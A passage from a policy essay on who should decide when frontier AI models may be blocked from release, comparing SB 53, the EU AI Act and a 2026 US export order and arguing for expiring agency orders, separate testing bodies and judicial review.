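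| | Who sets the aims | Who writes the details | Regular review | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's legislature | Each developer | A state department recommends changes every year | Decide whether a developer broke the law, if the Attorney General sues |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Parliament and member governments | Independent experts, through the code of practice | The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years | Cancel or change a fine that the Commission has imposed |
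| US action in June 2026 | Congress, in an export law that does not mention AI models | The Commerce Department, in a private letter | None | Set the order aside, if someone affected by it sues |

Legislatures should decide which harms justify stopping a model, how much risk the public should bear, and who has to prove what. These are political choices, and years of AI research do not qualify anyone to make them for everybody else. Dario Amodei, in a blog post quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), proposes limiting the government's blocking power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Such a list would exclude censorship. The law also needs rules about procedure, because the list would not have prevented the June order, which concerned cyberattacks and apparently drew on outside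 testing.

An agency seems better placed than a standards body to write the tests, mainly because it can change them sooner. It could issue urgent changes that take effect at once, as with the chip controls. Each change could expire after six months unless the agency had taken public comments and answered them, so that a mistaken or partisan rule would not last long by default. Developers might release three leading models in that time, so the agency would have to start the comment period immediately.

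The body that tests a model should also be separate from the official who can block it. The United States already has part of this arrangement, since CAISI assesses models and a different bureau issues the letters. If CAISI had to publish a summary of its findings with every order, Congress and the company could see whether the evidence supported the decision. The summary could leave out details of how to get around the safeguards.

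Judges are not well placed to decide how dangerous a model is, but they can check whether an agency followed its own rule and explained its decision. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts. Two years later the Supreme Court found the cancellation unlawful because the agency had not explained it adequately and had given no reason for rejecting an airbag requirement. This kind of review protects technical rules from political repeal and companies from arbitrary orders, but only when the government has to put its reasons on record.

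American courts may also demand more of regulators where a licence affects speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether model weights count as speech but would still build constitutional protections into any licensing system. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to approve a film promptly or go to court to justify banning it. A similar rule for models would let officials issue an order immediately in an emergency but require them to defend it in court within days.

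Conner would add a power for Congress to override an order. That power would be limited because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. The FRONTIER Act's approach would be more effective. Every order would expire unless officials renewed it with a new finding, so the government would have to keep justifying its decision to hold a model off the market. However, a dangerous model would return to the market if an agency missed the renewal deadline.
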